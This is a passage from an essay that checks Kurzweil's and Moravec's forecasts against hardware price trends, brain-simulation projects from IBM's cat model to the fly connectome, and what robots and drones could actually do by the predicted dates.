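| 2010 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 10^10 (home computer); 7 × 10^12 (Radeon HD 5870) | – |
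| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^13 (RTX 4090); 8 × 10^13 (RX 7600) | 4 × 10^14 at 8 bits (RTX 4090) |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^12 (H100) | 9 × 10^13 at 16 bits; 1.8 × 10^14 at 8 bits (average AI chip) |

The curve was close in 2001, when desktop machines ran at about 1,000 MIPS, within a factor of five of the formula. For 2010, its accuracy depends on which part of the computer one counts. Grace (2015), checking Moravec's forecasts for the research group AI Impacts, quotes his 2009 estimate of 10,000 MIPS for a home computer, a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2010. But AMD rated its Radeon HD 5870, a graphics card launched at $379 in 2009, at 2.7 trillion operations per second. That works out to 7 × 10^12 operations per second for $1,000, several times more than the formula required. Kurzweil had assumed cheap parallel calculation, so he deserves credit for his 2010 forecast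 and for the mouse level as drawn on the chart.

By 2023, hardware was far behind the curve. The 2023 post lists AMD's RX 7600 at $270 and Nvidia's RTX 4090 at $1,600. At full precision, they are about 140 and 200 times slower, respectively, than the formula predicts for their prices. A commenter corrected the post's figures for the RTX 4090, which can do 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. At that speed, it is 26 times too slow. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for networks in which half the numbers are zeros, but even then the card is 13 times too slow.

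According to newer figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the average dollar companies spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). Dividing by 8 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 1.8 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second for $1,000, about 600 times less than the formula's value for 2026. These chips are an even worse value at full (32-bit) precision. Nvidia's H100, at $26,000, does fewer such operations per second than the RTX 4090.

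Kurzweil's chart uses constant dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 90% between 2000 and 2025. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 2000 dollars would buy nearly twice the computing power given for 2026, but the hardware would still be about 300 times behind. All these speeds are theoretical maximums for the chip or card, without the rest of the computer.

The 1999 forecast allowed a bigger budget, $4,000 instead of $1,000, but it failed too. By 2023, four years after the deadline, $4,000 in 1999 dollars was equivalent to about $7,300, enough for four RTX 4090s. Together they would perform 2.6 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the target.

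His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. In 2001 he expected one to match the brain by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in 2011 and China's Tianhe-2 passed 3 × 10^16 in 2013, so he was only about three years too early.

Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that continues, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second at 8 bits in about 2037, 14 years after the date in the 2001 essay. A lower estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain would make the date earlier. According to a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. At 8 bits, $1,000 would buy that in about 2030.

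### Why growth did not keep accelerating

Kurzweil was right that the doubling times for information technology performance had been shrinking. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six series of performance data, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, growth at a constant rate could be statistically rejected, but growth with shrinking doubling times could not. The paper also discusses whether such a trend can last.

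Kurzweil's curve needed a new kind of hardware to continue. He expected flat silicon chips to stop improving by 2019, when their parts would be only a few atoms wide. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, each taking over as the previous technology ran out of room to improve. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Nanotube computers never reached the market, and the industry continued with silicon.

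A former chip designer who commented on the 2023 post saw the slowdown in a list of the cheapest computing available at different dates. Performance per dollar rose a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003, but the next hundredfold increase took nine years and the one after that took 11. The last interval probably overstates recent progress, because it compares a complete computer in 2012 with a graphics card alone in 2023.

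The post's author disagreed, having added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and found it "essentially on-trend". The chart covers so many powers of ten that an error of a factor of 140 looks small. The author estimated that computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 if the acceleration continued, and about ten times cheaper if growth were merely exponential. A thousandfold gain in seven years would mean about a fifteenfold gain between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured a gain of two and a half times.

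The same data fit poorly with Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which more spending speeds up progress. Quarterly spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's sample rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, but performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, while his curve more than doubles every year. Three years is a short test, and progress was uneven. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, after a gain of only 23% the year before. Still, nothing yet suggests that growth has returned to his curve.

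### Moravec's speed and memory targets

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take less speed, and on speed his forecast has held up much better. In 1998 he put the power of a human brain at 100 million MIPS, or about 10^14 operations per second, and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. At the prices of the two 2023 graphics cards, $1,000 buys between half and four-fifths of that speed at full precision. At the RTX 4090's price, it buys four times that speed at 8 bits. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,870 in 2023, which would buy about 1.5 × 10^14 full-precision operations per second at the RX 7600's price.

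However, Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind, and a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel pieces. In Grace's check, computing cost about $3 per billion operations per second in 2015, so $1,000 bought only about 3 × 10^11 operations per second. That is far less than a graphics card's rating but in line with Moravec's curve. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought a hundred times as much by then.

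Grace also notes that in 2009 Moravec thought it would take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the brain. She treats this as a delay, which it was compared with the 2020s. But Moravec had allowed 30 or 40 years in his 1999 magazine article, which gives the same range of 2029 to 2039.

The computing power for Moravec's animal stages came early. By Grace's prices, $1,000 already bought more than the mouselike robot's 100,000 MIPS in 2015, five years earlier than evenly spaced generations would imply. It also roughly covered the 300,000 MIPS of the 2003 version, which wasn't due until about 2033. The RTX 4090 has more than ten times the 5 million MIPS that Moravec assigned to the monkeylike robot. So a lack of processing speed can't explain why a robot built in 2026 lacks a mouse's abilities.

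Graphics cards fall far short on memory. Moravec estimated that each synapse stores about one byte, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses holds 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that. Per $1,000 spent, memory falls short by a factor of about 6,700 with that card and 3,400 with the 8-gigabyte RX 7600. Hard disks can store 100 terabytes for a few thousand dollars, but they are far too slow to supply a processor that needs much of the data many times a second.

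Moravec had expected memory and speed to grow together, at roughly one megabyte for each MIPS, but speed has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the speed of AI chips doubles about every 2.3 years and their memory capacity only about every four. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that the price of ordinary computer memory fell tenfold every five years on average between 1957 and 2020, but much more slowly after 2010. A consumer card would need a 4,000-fold increase in memory, or 12 doublings, to have what Moravec wanted. At one doubling every four years, that would happen in about 2070.

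This forecast failed if a machine needs a byte for every synapse to do what a brain does, because cheap human-level hardware is then still decades away. If most of that storage is unnecessary, Moravec's hardware date was about right.

### How volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil made well over a hundred other predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, on subjects from clothing to warfare. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two assessments of them. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated statements as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false, and one of them rated all 172. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false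 or weakly false.

Kurzweil had given himself 127 out of 147, or 86%. His list differs in length from Armstrong's because they divided the text differently, which can change a score a great deal. If one prediction fails and three others depend on it, an author can call that one mistake while an assessor counts four. Vague wording also allows generous readings, but it would take a very generous one to turn 42% into 86%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

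Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. Kurzweil did much worse this time. The volunteers rated about half the statements false, another 15% weakly false, and 24% true or weakly true. They agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they rated false. Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly.

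These percentages measure how many statements came true, not how hard they were to predict. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore whether a prediction was specific or trivial. One volunteer from the earlier round gave the example of Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so an obvious remark about ordinary roads offset a failed forecast. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single error about the price of computing can make a dozen statements about its uses false.

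A commenter who had graded some of the earlier predictions thought Kurzweil's 2019 list mostly overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and was considerably better on software, a distinction Armstrong's totals do not make. There was no sign of carbon nanotube chips, while speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years.

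## Simulated mouse, cat and fly brains, 2005 to 2026

Since 2005, several large projects have tried to recreate animal brains in computers, much as Kurzweil hoped to copy the human brain. In their announcements, they used animal names to describe the size of their simulations. A "cat-scale" simulation has about as many model neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex is estimated to have.

A group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha was using such labels by 2007. Modha (2007) announced "rat-scale" simulations of the cortex in *Supercomputing 2007*. The group ran larger simulations on each new supercomputer it could use, and Modha (2009) listed the series up to cat scale in *Archives for 2009*. The last row of the table, from *10^14* by Wong, Preissl and colleagues, describes a simulated computer chip design.

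| Date | IBM's label | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 40% of mouse | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 TB | 10 times |
| April 2007 | rat | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 TB | 10 times |
| March 2009 | 1% of human | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 TB | 100 to 1,000 times |
| November 2009 | cat | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 TB | 100 to 1,000 times |
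| 2012 | – | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.5 PB | 1,542 times |

The labels are imprecise even as neuron counts, because they refer only to the cortex and depend on which estimate of its neurons one uses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the mouse neocortex at about 8.6 million neurons, by which estimate IBM's simulation of "40% of a mouse" would have nearly as many neurons as a whole mouse neocortex. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues later counted 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex, less than a sixth of the number in IBM's cat simulation.

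### IBM's cat and Markram's objection

IBM presented the cat-scale model in November 2009 in the paper *The Cat is Out of the Bag*. The model ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. That memory, about 17 bytes per synapse, largely determined the size of the model. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing.

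Each model neuron was a single point that added up its inputs, fired when they were strong enough and adapted its firing rate. The synapses could strengthen or weaken. Nobody had a wiring diagram of a cat's cortex, so the team connected the neurons at random, using statistics on how often different types of cell connect to each other. Most of these statistics came from a detailed study of the cat.

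The researchers then stimulated the model with a pattern in the shape of the IBM logo. Activity spread through the layers of the simulated cortex much as it does in recordings from real brains. In other runs, the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. Modha warned readers that the model was not learning the logo, and that the simulated rat did not sniff cheese and the simulated cat did not chase the rat. He said neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks. Press coverage left out some of this caution. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reported that the group had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat.

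Within days Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival project called Blue Brain, sent an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He called the announcement a scam and a "mass deception of the public". Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) reprinted his main objection, which was that IBM used point neurons, with no branches and no detailed ion channels. In a real neuron, signals interact along branches studded with ion channels before they reach the cell body. Markram reckoned that IBM's neurons therefore left out 99.999% of the brain.

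Scientific American wrote that the main question was what it means to model a cat's brain, and noted that both groups' models ran far slower than real time. Markram was right that having as many neurons as a cat's brain doesn't make a model equivalent to one. But neither side proposed a test of behaviour. Markram's standard was also about how a model is built, and a model with every branch of every neuron might behave no more like a cat than IBM's did.

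### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project promised

Blue Brain began in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and ended in 2024. The team first set out to model a column of rat cortex, a cylinder of about 10,000 neurons, and had done so by 2008. It planned to combine many such columns into a model of a rat brain, and then a human one. The Human Brain Project, which Markram conceived and the European Commission funded with about a billion euros, ran from 2013 to 2023.

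| Promise | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain: a rat brain of 100 million cells | 2014 | a circuit of a million cells, reported in 2011 |
| Markram in 2009: a human brain within ten years | 2019 | an atlas of cells in the mouse brain; predicted wiring for the mouse neocortex |
| Human Brain Project: a human brain | 2023 | atlases, software and shared computing services |
| Markram in 2020: first draft of a whole mouse brain | 2024 to 2028 | by 2024, detailed models of most parts and simplified models of the rest |

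Markram (2012) also suggested in Scientific American that a digital whole brain might be possible by 2020. Blue Brain's first major publication, in 2015, was much smaller in scale than any of these plans. It described a simulated piece of rat brain the size of a grain of sand, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses (Scientific American, *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*).

The project's last big model of the rat had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, all in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The team placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities found in real tissue. The software put possible synapses wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, then removed most of them until the density matched measurements. To imitate the movement of a whisker, the team injected current into the neurons that carry such signals to the cortex. The response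 matched animal recordings to within milliseconds. Switching off chosen neurons also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers had silenced the same kinds of neuron with light.

These are real tests of activity in a patch of tissue, but the model had no body and produced no behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some of the comparison data came from whisker and visual areas, although the model represented a different part of the cortex. They also cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who objected that the method produces a brain whose connections are realistic only statistically.

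It is harder to say how far the Blue Brain Project got with the mouse. Its *Press Resources* lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. The neuron count is that of a whole mouse brain, but the synapse count is the same as the project's 2019 prediction for the neocortex alone, which has about a seventh of the brain's neurons, so the two totals probably don't describe one working simulation. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes success as removing the main obstacles to building such models semi-automatically.

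Markram told Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that he had expected neuroscientists to share far more data than they did. He also described the ten-year promise as a vision and said the grants had set narrower scientific milestones. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* partly supports him. It quotes a 2012 statement of the project's goal, which was to "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. The project did reasonably well by that standard, and its computing platform, EBRAINS, continues. But Markram had given the dates in public, and the project ended without the simulated human brain, as Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reports.

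### SyNAPSE and brain-like chips

IBM's cat simulation was a step in designing a chip. SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, funded electronics that worked more like a brain, and its goals used animal names to describe behaviour as well as size. In its 2008 call for proposals, DARPA asked for a system of about a million neurons that performed at "mouse" level in a virtual environment, and later for one of about 100 million neurons that performed at "cat" level in a robot. These neuron counts are roughly a seventy-fifth of a mouse's and a twelfth of a cat's.

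IBM's TrueNorth chip appeared in 2014 with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and used only about 70 milliwatts. In 2009 Modha had described future chips with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses each, so TrueNorth matched the neuron count but had about a fortieth of the synapses. IBM demonstrated the chip by using it to identify people, cars and bicycles in street video, after training the network on ordinary computers. This is a useful ability, but only a small part of what a mouse can do.

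Before making the chip, IBM simulated many copies of it, and the 2012 run by Wong and colleagues had six times as many neurons as a human brain. In 2009 Modha had forecast that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time in 2019, on a supercomputer with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 10^18 operations per second. The 2012 simulation passed human scale by neuron count seven years before that date, but it ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The first supercomputer officially ranked at 10^18 operations per second, Frontier, arrived in 2022, three years later than forecast.

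Later machines of this kind, called neuromorphic because their circuits imitate neurons, are named after or compared to animals with larger brains, but only on the basis of hardware capacity. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1.15 billion neurons. Intel compared this to an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but said the machine wasn't meant for modelling brains. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) has about 2 billion neurons and is named after the macaque, which has about 6 billion.

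### A fly brain with real wiring

The fruit fly is the largest animal for which modellers can use the actual wiring of an adult brain. The wiring diagram that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024 required about 33 person-years of manual corrections to the software's tracing of the neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this diagram into a working model the same year. As described by Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, the model has over 127,400 neurons. Each is a point that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The more synapses the diagram shows between two neurons, the stronger their connection in the model. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depends on the chemical it releases, which other software had predicted from the images.

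Only one number was left to fit, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the model. The team set it to reproduce one known reaction, in which a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis fires at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. They then activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that sense movement of the antennae, to predict which cells would respond and which were necessary for feeding or grooming. They compared these predictions with recordings, and with experiments on live flies in which they switched neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

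This is much better evidence of function than any of the mammal-scale models had produced. The fly model used the kind of neuron that Markram had dismissed, but its wiring was different. Still, the circuits for feeding and grooming are among the fly's best understood, and the team had tuned the model on one of them. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also omits the direct electrical contacts between neurons and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. It has no body, so "grooming" means that the right neurons fired.

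Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring of the fly's visual system but let training set the unknown properties of its roughly 45,000 neurons. After they trained the model to detect motion in film clips, its motion-sensing cells responded most strongly to motion in particular directions, as the same cells do in real flies. This resemblance largely disappeared when the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses.

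Researchers have developed simulated fly bodies separately from brain models. NeuroMechFly, built from X-ray scans, has 65 body segments and can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) made a body that walks and flies, including fast turns copied from real flies. Artificial neural networks trained for the task control that body, so its skill is not evidence that a copied brain works. Researchers have begun to combine brain and body models. In one NeuroMechFly experiment, a virtual fly used Lappalainen's model to process what it saw while following another fly, and simpler controllers did the rest.

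BAAIWorm (2024) comes closer to simulating a nervous system that runs a body. It models 136 of the 300 neurons in *C. elegans* and controls a virtual worm whose movements change what it senses. The model produces only one behaviour, zigzagging toward food.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The paper's title, as reported by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), gives the simulation's size as 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation includes the detail that Markram found missing from IBM's neurons. It models each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments and tracks the voltage and the flow of ions in every compartment.

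One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, a co-author, told GeekWire (2025) that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. At Fugaku's rated speed of 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, each simulated second could have used up to 1.4 × 10^19 operations. That is over 100,000 times the 10^14 per second that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for an entire mouse brain with simpler neurons, though much of the machine's capacity may have gone unused.

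The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the cortex in a resting state. The simulation has no plasticity, so it can't learn, and its sensory input is sketchy. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole regions respond, for example when an animal is alert or hungry. Arkhipov said that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku, but that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

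### Missing data or missing understanding

Scale came before behaviour because a team can buy a bigger supercomputer to add neurons, and can fill in averages where measurements are missing. Behaviour, however, depends on the actual values. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its strength, the receptors it uses or how it changes with experience. The largest volume of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the brain.

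Recordings of activity are just as incomplete. The best methods follow about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, but take only two images a second, which is too slow to see single signals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Coverage of chemical signals is worse. The mouse brain contains 500 to 850 different peptides, about half of them classical signalling molecules, and sensors exist for only a few.

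*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Fly simulations support this view, because even very simple model neurons were informative when connected according to measured wiring. Work on predicting neural activity in *C. elegans* also supports it, because each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Extrapolating from this trend, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms instead of 284.

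More data would be expensive, but the cost is falling. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the traced neurons by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since reduced the need for correction so much that, for cubic-millimetre pieces of brain, correction costs about as much as imaging.

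Others think the deeper problem is that nobody knows what the data would have to explain. Critics quoted in downes.ca's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* complained that the project tested no particular hypothesis, so the simulation became an end in itself. A more technical version of the objection is that many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce the same overall activity, so a model can match a recording for the wrong reasons.

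In 2020, the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse visual cortex. The team had adjusted its connections until the neurons fired as they do in live mice. In 2023, researchers compared the model with live mice on a measure that hadn't been used for the fitting, the electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and the two didn't match. To reproduce the currents, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

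The two explanations overlap, because a modeller who doesn't know which details matter can't know which data to collect, but they imply different next steps. If the only problem is a lack of data, mapping a mouse brain is worth starting now. If understanding is also lacking, it is better to start with an animal small enough for researchers to measure nearly everything, then remove one detail at a time from the model and see when the behaviour fails. On the evidence so far, the second plan looks stronger, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same order, even though they emphasise data.

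Their summary contains a new forecast that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, small fish and bees, might be built within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike IBM's cat simulation, such a model would have to pass tests of whether it behaves like the animal, including how it responds when researchers disturb its neurons.

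## What robots could do when the animal dates arrived

Moravec forecast what robots would do, so the test of his forecasts is what robots could do in the years he named, not what brain simulations achieved.

### Chores in 2010

In Scientific American, Moravec predicted that by about 2010 people would be able to program a person-sized robot for almost any simple chore, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages or taking out the garbage. By his own estimate, home computers were already fast enough for this lizardlike stage, so computing power was not the obstacle.

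Nobody sold such a robot in 2010, though several machines each did part of its work. iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, on sale since 2002, mostly wandered about and turned when it bumped into something, but a rival released in 2010, the Neato XV-11, mapped the room with a laser. Aethon's TUG carts carried linen and medicines around hospitals on routes that installers had mapped. In warehouses, Kiva Systems' vehicles carried whole shelves to human packers and found their way by reading bar codes on the floor, a kind of navigation that Moravec had classed as insectlike.

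The PR2 came closest to the lizardlike robot. Willow Garage, a Californian robotics laboratory, began selling it in 2010 for $400,000. It was about as big as a person, with wheels and two arms, and researchers could program it for their own purposes. It could open doors and plug itself in to recharge. A team at Berkeley used one to fold 50 unfamiliar towels without a failure, at about 25 minutes a towel. Laboratories therefore had a robot of roughly the promised kind, but each chore took a research project, and the results were not good enough for household use.

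The promise had not come true by 2010, or by 2020, the date in Moravec's later versions. Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on concrete tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. The right-hand column of the table draws on their review.

| Moravec's example | 2010 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | on sale | on sale and very common |
| Dusting | no product | robots wipe surfaces in demonstrations, some of them in unfamiliar homes |
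| Delivering packages | inside hospitals, on mapped routes | food deliveries to paying customers in parts of a few cities |
| Taking out the garbage | no product | only parts of the job demonstrated |

Taking out the garbage has turned out to be surprisingly hard for robots. According to Rivière and Denain, Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus dropped a bag into an outdoor bin, but it hadn't taken the bag out of an indoor bin or carried it anywhere. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics took a bag out of a building by lift, at about a tenth of human speed. It has only one arm, so someone has to close the bag for it.

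Moravec was much more accurate about the step before the lizardlike robot. He expected the first mass-market robot to be a small vacuum cleaner that fitted under furniture, learned its way around the home and returned to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Companies were selling robots with all these features by the end of the 2010s, and the first Roomba cost $200, a fifth of the price he expected. He then expected vacuum cleaners to gain arms for dusting and picking things up, but this part of the forecast failed. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates much larger errors than handling objects does, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

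### Rewards and penalties in 2020

By 2020 researchers had reinforcement learning, the method Moravec wanted for his mouselike robot. Engineers often write the rewards and penalties much as he described them.

Learning by trial and error had already worked on real robots. In 2018 Google researchers reported that, after about 580,000 practice grasps by seven robot arms, their system picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. A team from Berkeley and Google had a small four-legged robot learn to walk in about two hours of practice. Other groups trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then copied the result into a robot. OpenAI did this with a robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube in 2019, and a group in Zurich did it with a four-legged robot that crossed mud and rubble in 2020.

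But Moravec had promised a general-purpose robot that would keep learning as it worked in its owner's house. Each of these systems learned one skill, mostly before it went into use. The nearest commercial equivalent was probably the warehouse picking arm. By 2020, arms from the Californian company Covariant were sorting electrical parts in a German warehouse, using software that had learned partly by trial and error. A household vacuum cleaner of that year could remember the floor plan, but it didn't learn to clean better from penalties for hitting chairs.

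Moravec correctly predicted the technique but not the product. His optimism was common. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983, for example, a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

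Matching a real mouse is a much higher standard than Moravec's, since he promised only that his robots would improve "slowly but surely". Mathis (2024), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which mice explored a labyrinth and then learned to find its water spout in around ten tries. In another, mice learned to visit four reward sites in a repeating order. The sites moved from one task to the next, but the pattern stayed the same. After enough tasks, the mice could use that pattern to infer where to go on the first trial.

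The mouse's ten tries can't fairly be compared directly with the robot arms' 580,000 grasps, because the tasks differ and a mouse starts with everything evolution has built into it, while the arms had to learn grasping almost from nothing. Still, a mouselike robot in a new house would have to learn at something closer to the mouse's rate, because nobody would let it practise a chore half a million times.

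### Robots built like insects

Moravec thought robots had already reached insect level when he wrote in 1999, so that level has to be judged separately. He compared commercial robots that lost their guide marks to ants that had lost a scent trail. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had been deliberately building insect-like robots since the mid-1980s.

Most robot programs of the time built a model of the surroundings from sensor readings, planned a route through the model and then moved the robot. In a 1986 paper, Brooks proposed replacing the model with a stack of simple control layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it toward places it could see in the distance. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower layers kept working if a higher one failed. He called this the subsumption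 architecture.

His best-known robot of this kind was Genghis, a six-legged machine from the end of the decade that clambered over obstacles and used infrared sensors to follow warm bodies. It had no map and no central plan. It walked using several dozen small programs that ran simultaneously and exchanged simple signals. Moravec was taking nearly the opposite approach, working toward detailed three-dimensional maps that needed 1,000 MIPS.

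Brooks writes in *Peer Review* that this design led directly to the Roomba, which had by then sold over 30 million units. He had suggested robot vacuum cleaners in a conference paper, but removed the idea from the next version after a scathing review. Brooks co-founded iRobot, so he has an interest in crediting the design, but the way early Roombas moved supports his claim. They covered a floor by bumping, turning and following walls, with very little computing.

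The Roomba is the strongest candidate for an insect-level product. It gets around a cluttered room, usually frees itself when it gets stuck, and finds its charger as an insect might find food. But a cockroach also hides, flees, looks for mates and copes with places it wasn't prepared for. Brooks had reproduced a plausible style of insect control and a small part of what insects do.

### The bee and the drone

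Piekniewski argued in 2024 that machines still hadn't reached the insect level that Kurzweil's chart gives for 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, recognise a particular type of flower, take nectar and find its way back to the hive without satellite navigation, many times a day. If a $1,000 computer could match an insect brain, he reasoned, an army should have a drone that can fly miles into enemy territory, pick a target, drop a grenade and return to base. The drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled, so he concluded that Kurzweil's insect date was at least 23 years too early. Adding a similar delay to the date for human-level machines moved it to the late 2040s.

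His military example is weaker than his bee example because an army may want a person to choose the target, and a cheap drone that never comes back can be better value than one that does. Some drones in Ukraine could already steer themselves over the last stretch once an operator had picked a target. Civilian drones do more of the bee's round trip. Rivière and Denain report that Wing and Zipline both deliver food by drone in a few American cities. These drones fly to a customer, drop off the food and return, but they are given the address in advance and can use satellite positioning.

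Drones can also fly without satellite navigation. Flyability's Elios 3 inspects caves, mine shafts and the insides of boilers, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals take too long for a pilot on Earth to steer it. In 2023, a drone from the University of Zurich beat three champion human pilots in races, using only its camera and motion sensors to find its position, though its designers had trained it for that particular course.

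Researchers have copied the bee most closely in how it finds its way home. Honeybees leaving the hive for the first time make short flights around it, apparently to learn what the surroundings look like. *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024) uses similar flights to train a neural network to convert a robot's current view into the direction of home. The robot can then travel much farther and head back by odometry, adding up its own movements. Odometry drifts, but if the robot ends up within the area of its learning flights, the network can guide it the rest of the way.

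In the same year, researchers at Delft flew a 56-gram drone back along routes of up to 100 metres, using compressed images that took up less than two kilobytes. This kind of homing therefore needs very little memory, and recognising flowers may need little computation. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a model of a bee's brain that tells a plus sign from a multiplication sign with very few neurons. The model did much better when it copied the bees' habit of scanning only the lower half of each pattern, because the movement leaves the neurons a simpler problem to solve.

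Engineers have built most parts of a foraging trip, but separately. No drone makes trips all day without satellite navigation, searching miles of unfamiliar country for something useful and bringing it home. By that standard, Piekniewski was right in 2024, and insect-level AI is 25 years late as of December 2026. But Kurzweil's insect-level forecast concerned only hardware, so the delay doesn't count against it. Piekniewski's date for human-level intelligence is weaker than his point about bees, because it assumes that machines must match an insect before they can match a person.

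### Putting software through animal tests

Comparing a robot with a bee tests the robot's wings and batteries as well as its software. Researchers can test the software separately by giving it a simulated body and problems from experiments on animal cognition. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a virtual arena for this purpose, in which an agent has to reach food, for example by going around a barrier or remembering where the food went after it disappeared from view.

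The arena was the basis of a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that the organisers hid the test problems at first, so entrants had to train their agents on arenas they designed themselves. Hiding the problems matters because reinforcement learning can produce excellent scores on a problem an agent has practised millions of times, while an animal in a laboratory often has to solve one it has never met.

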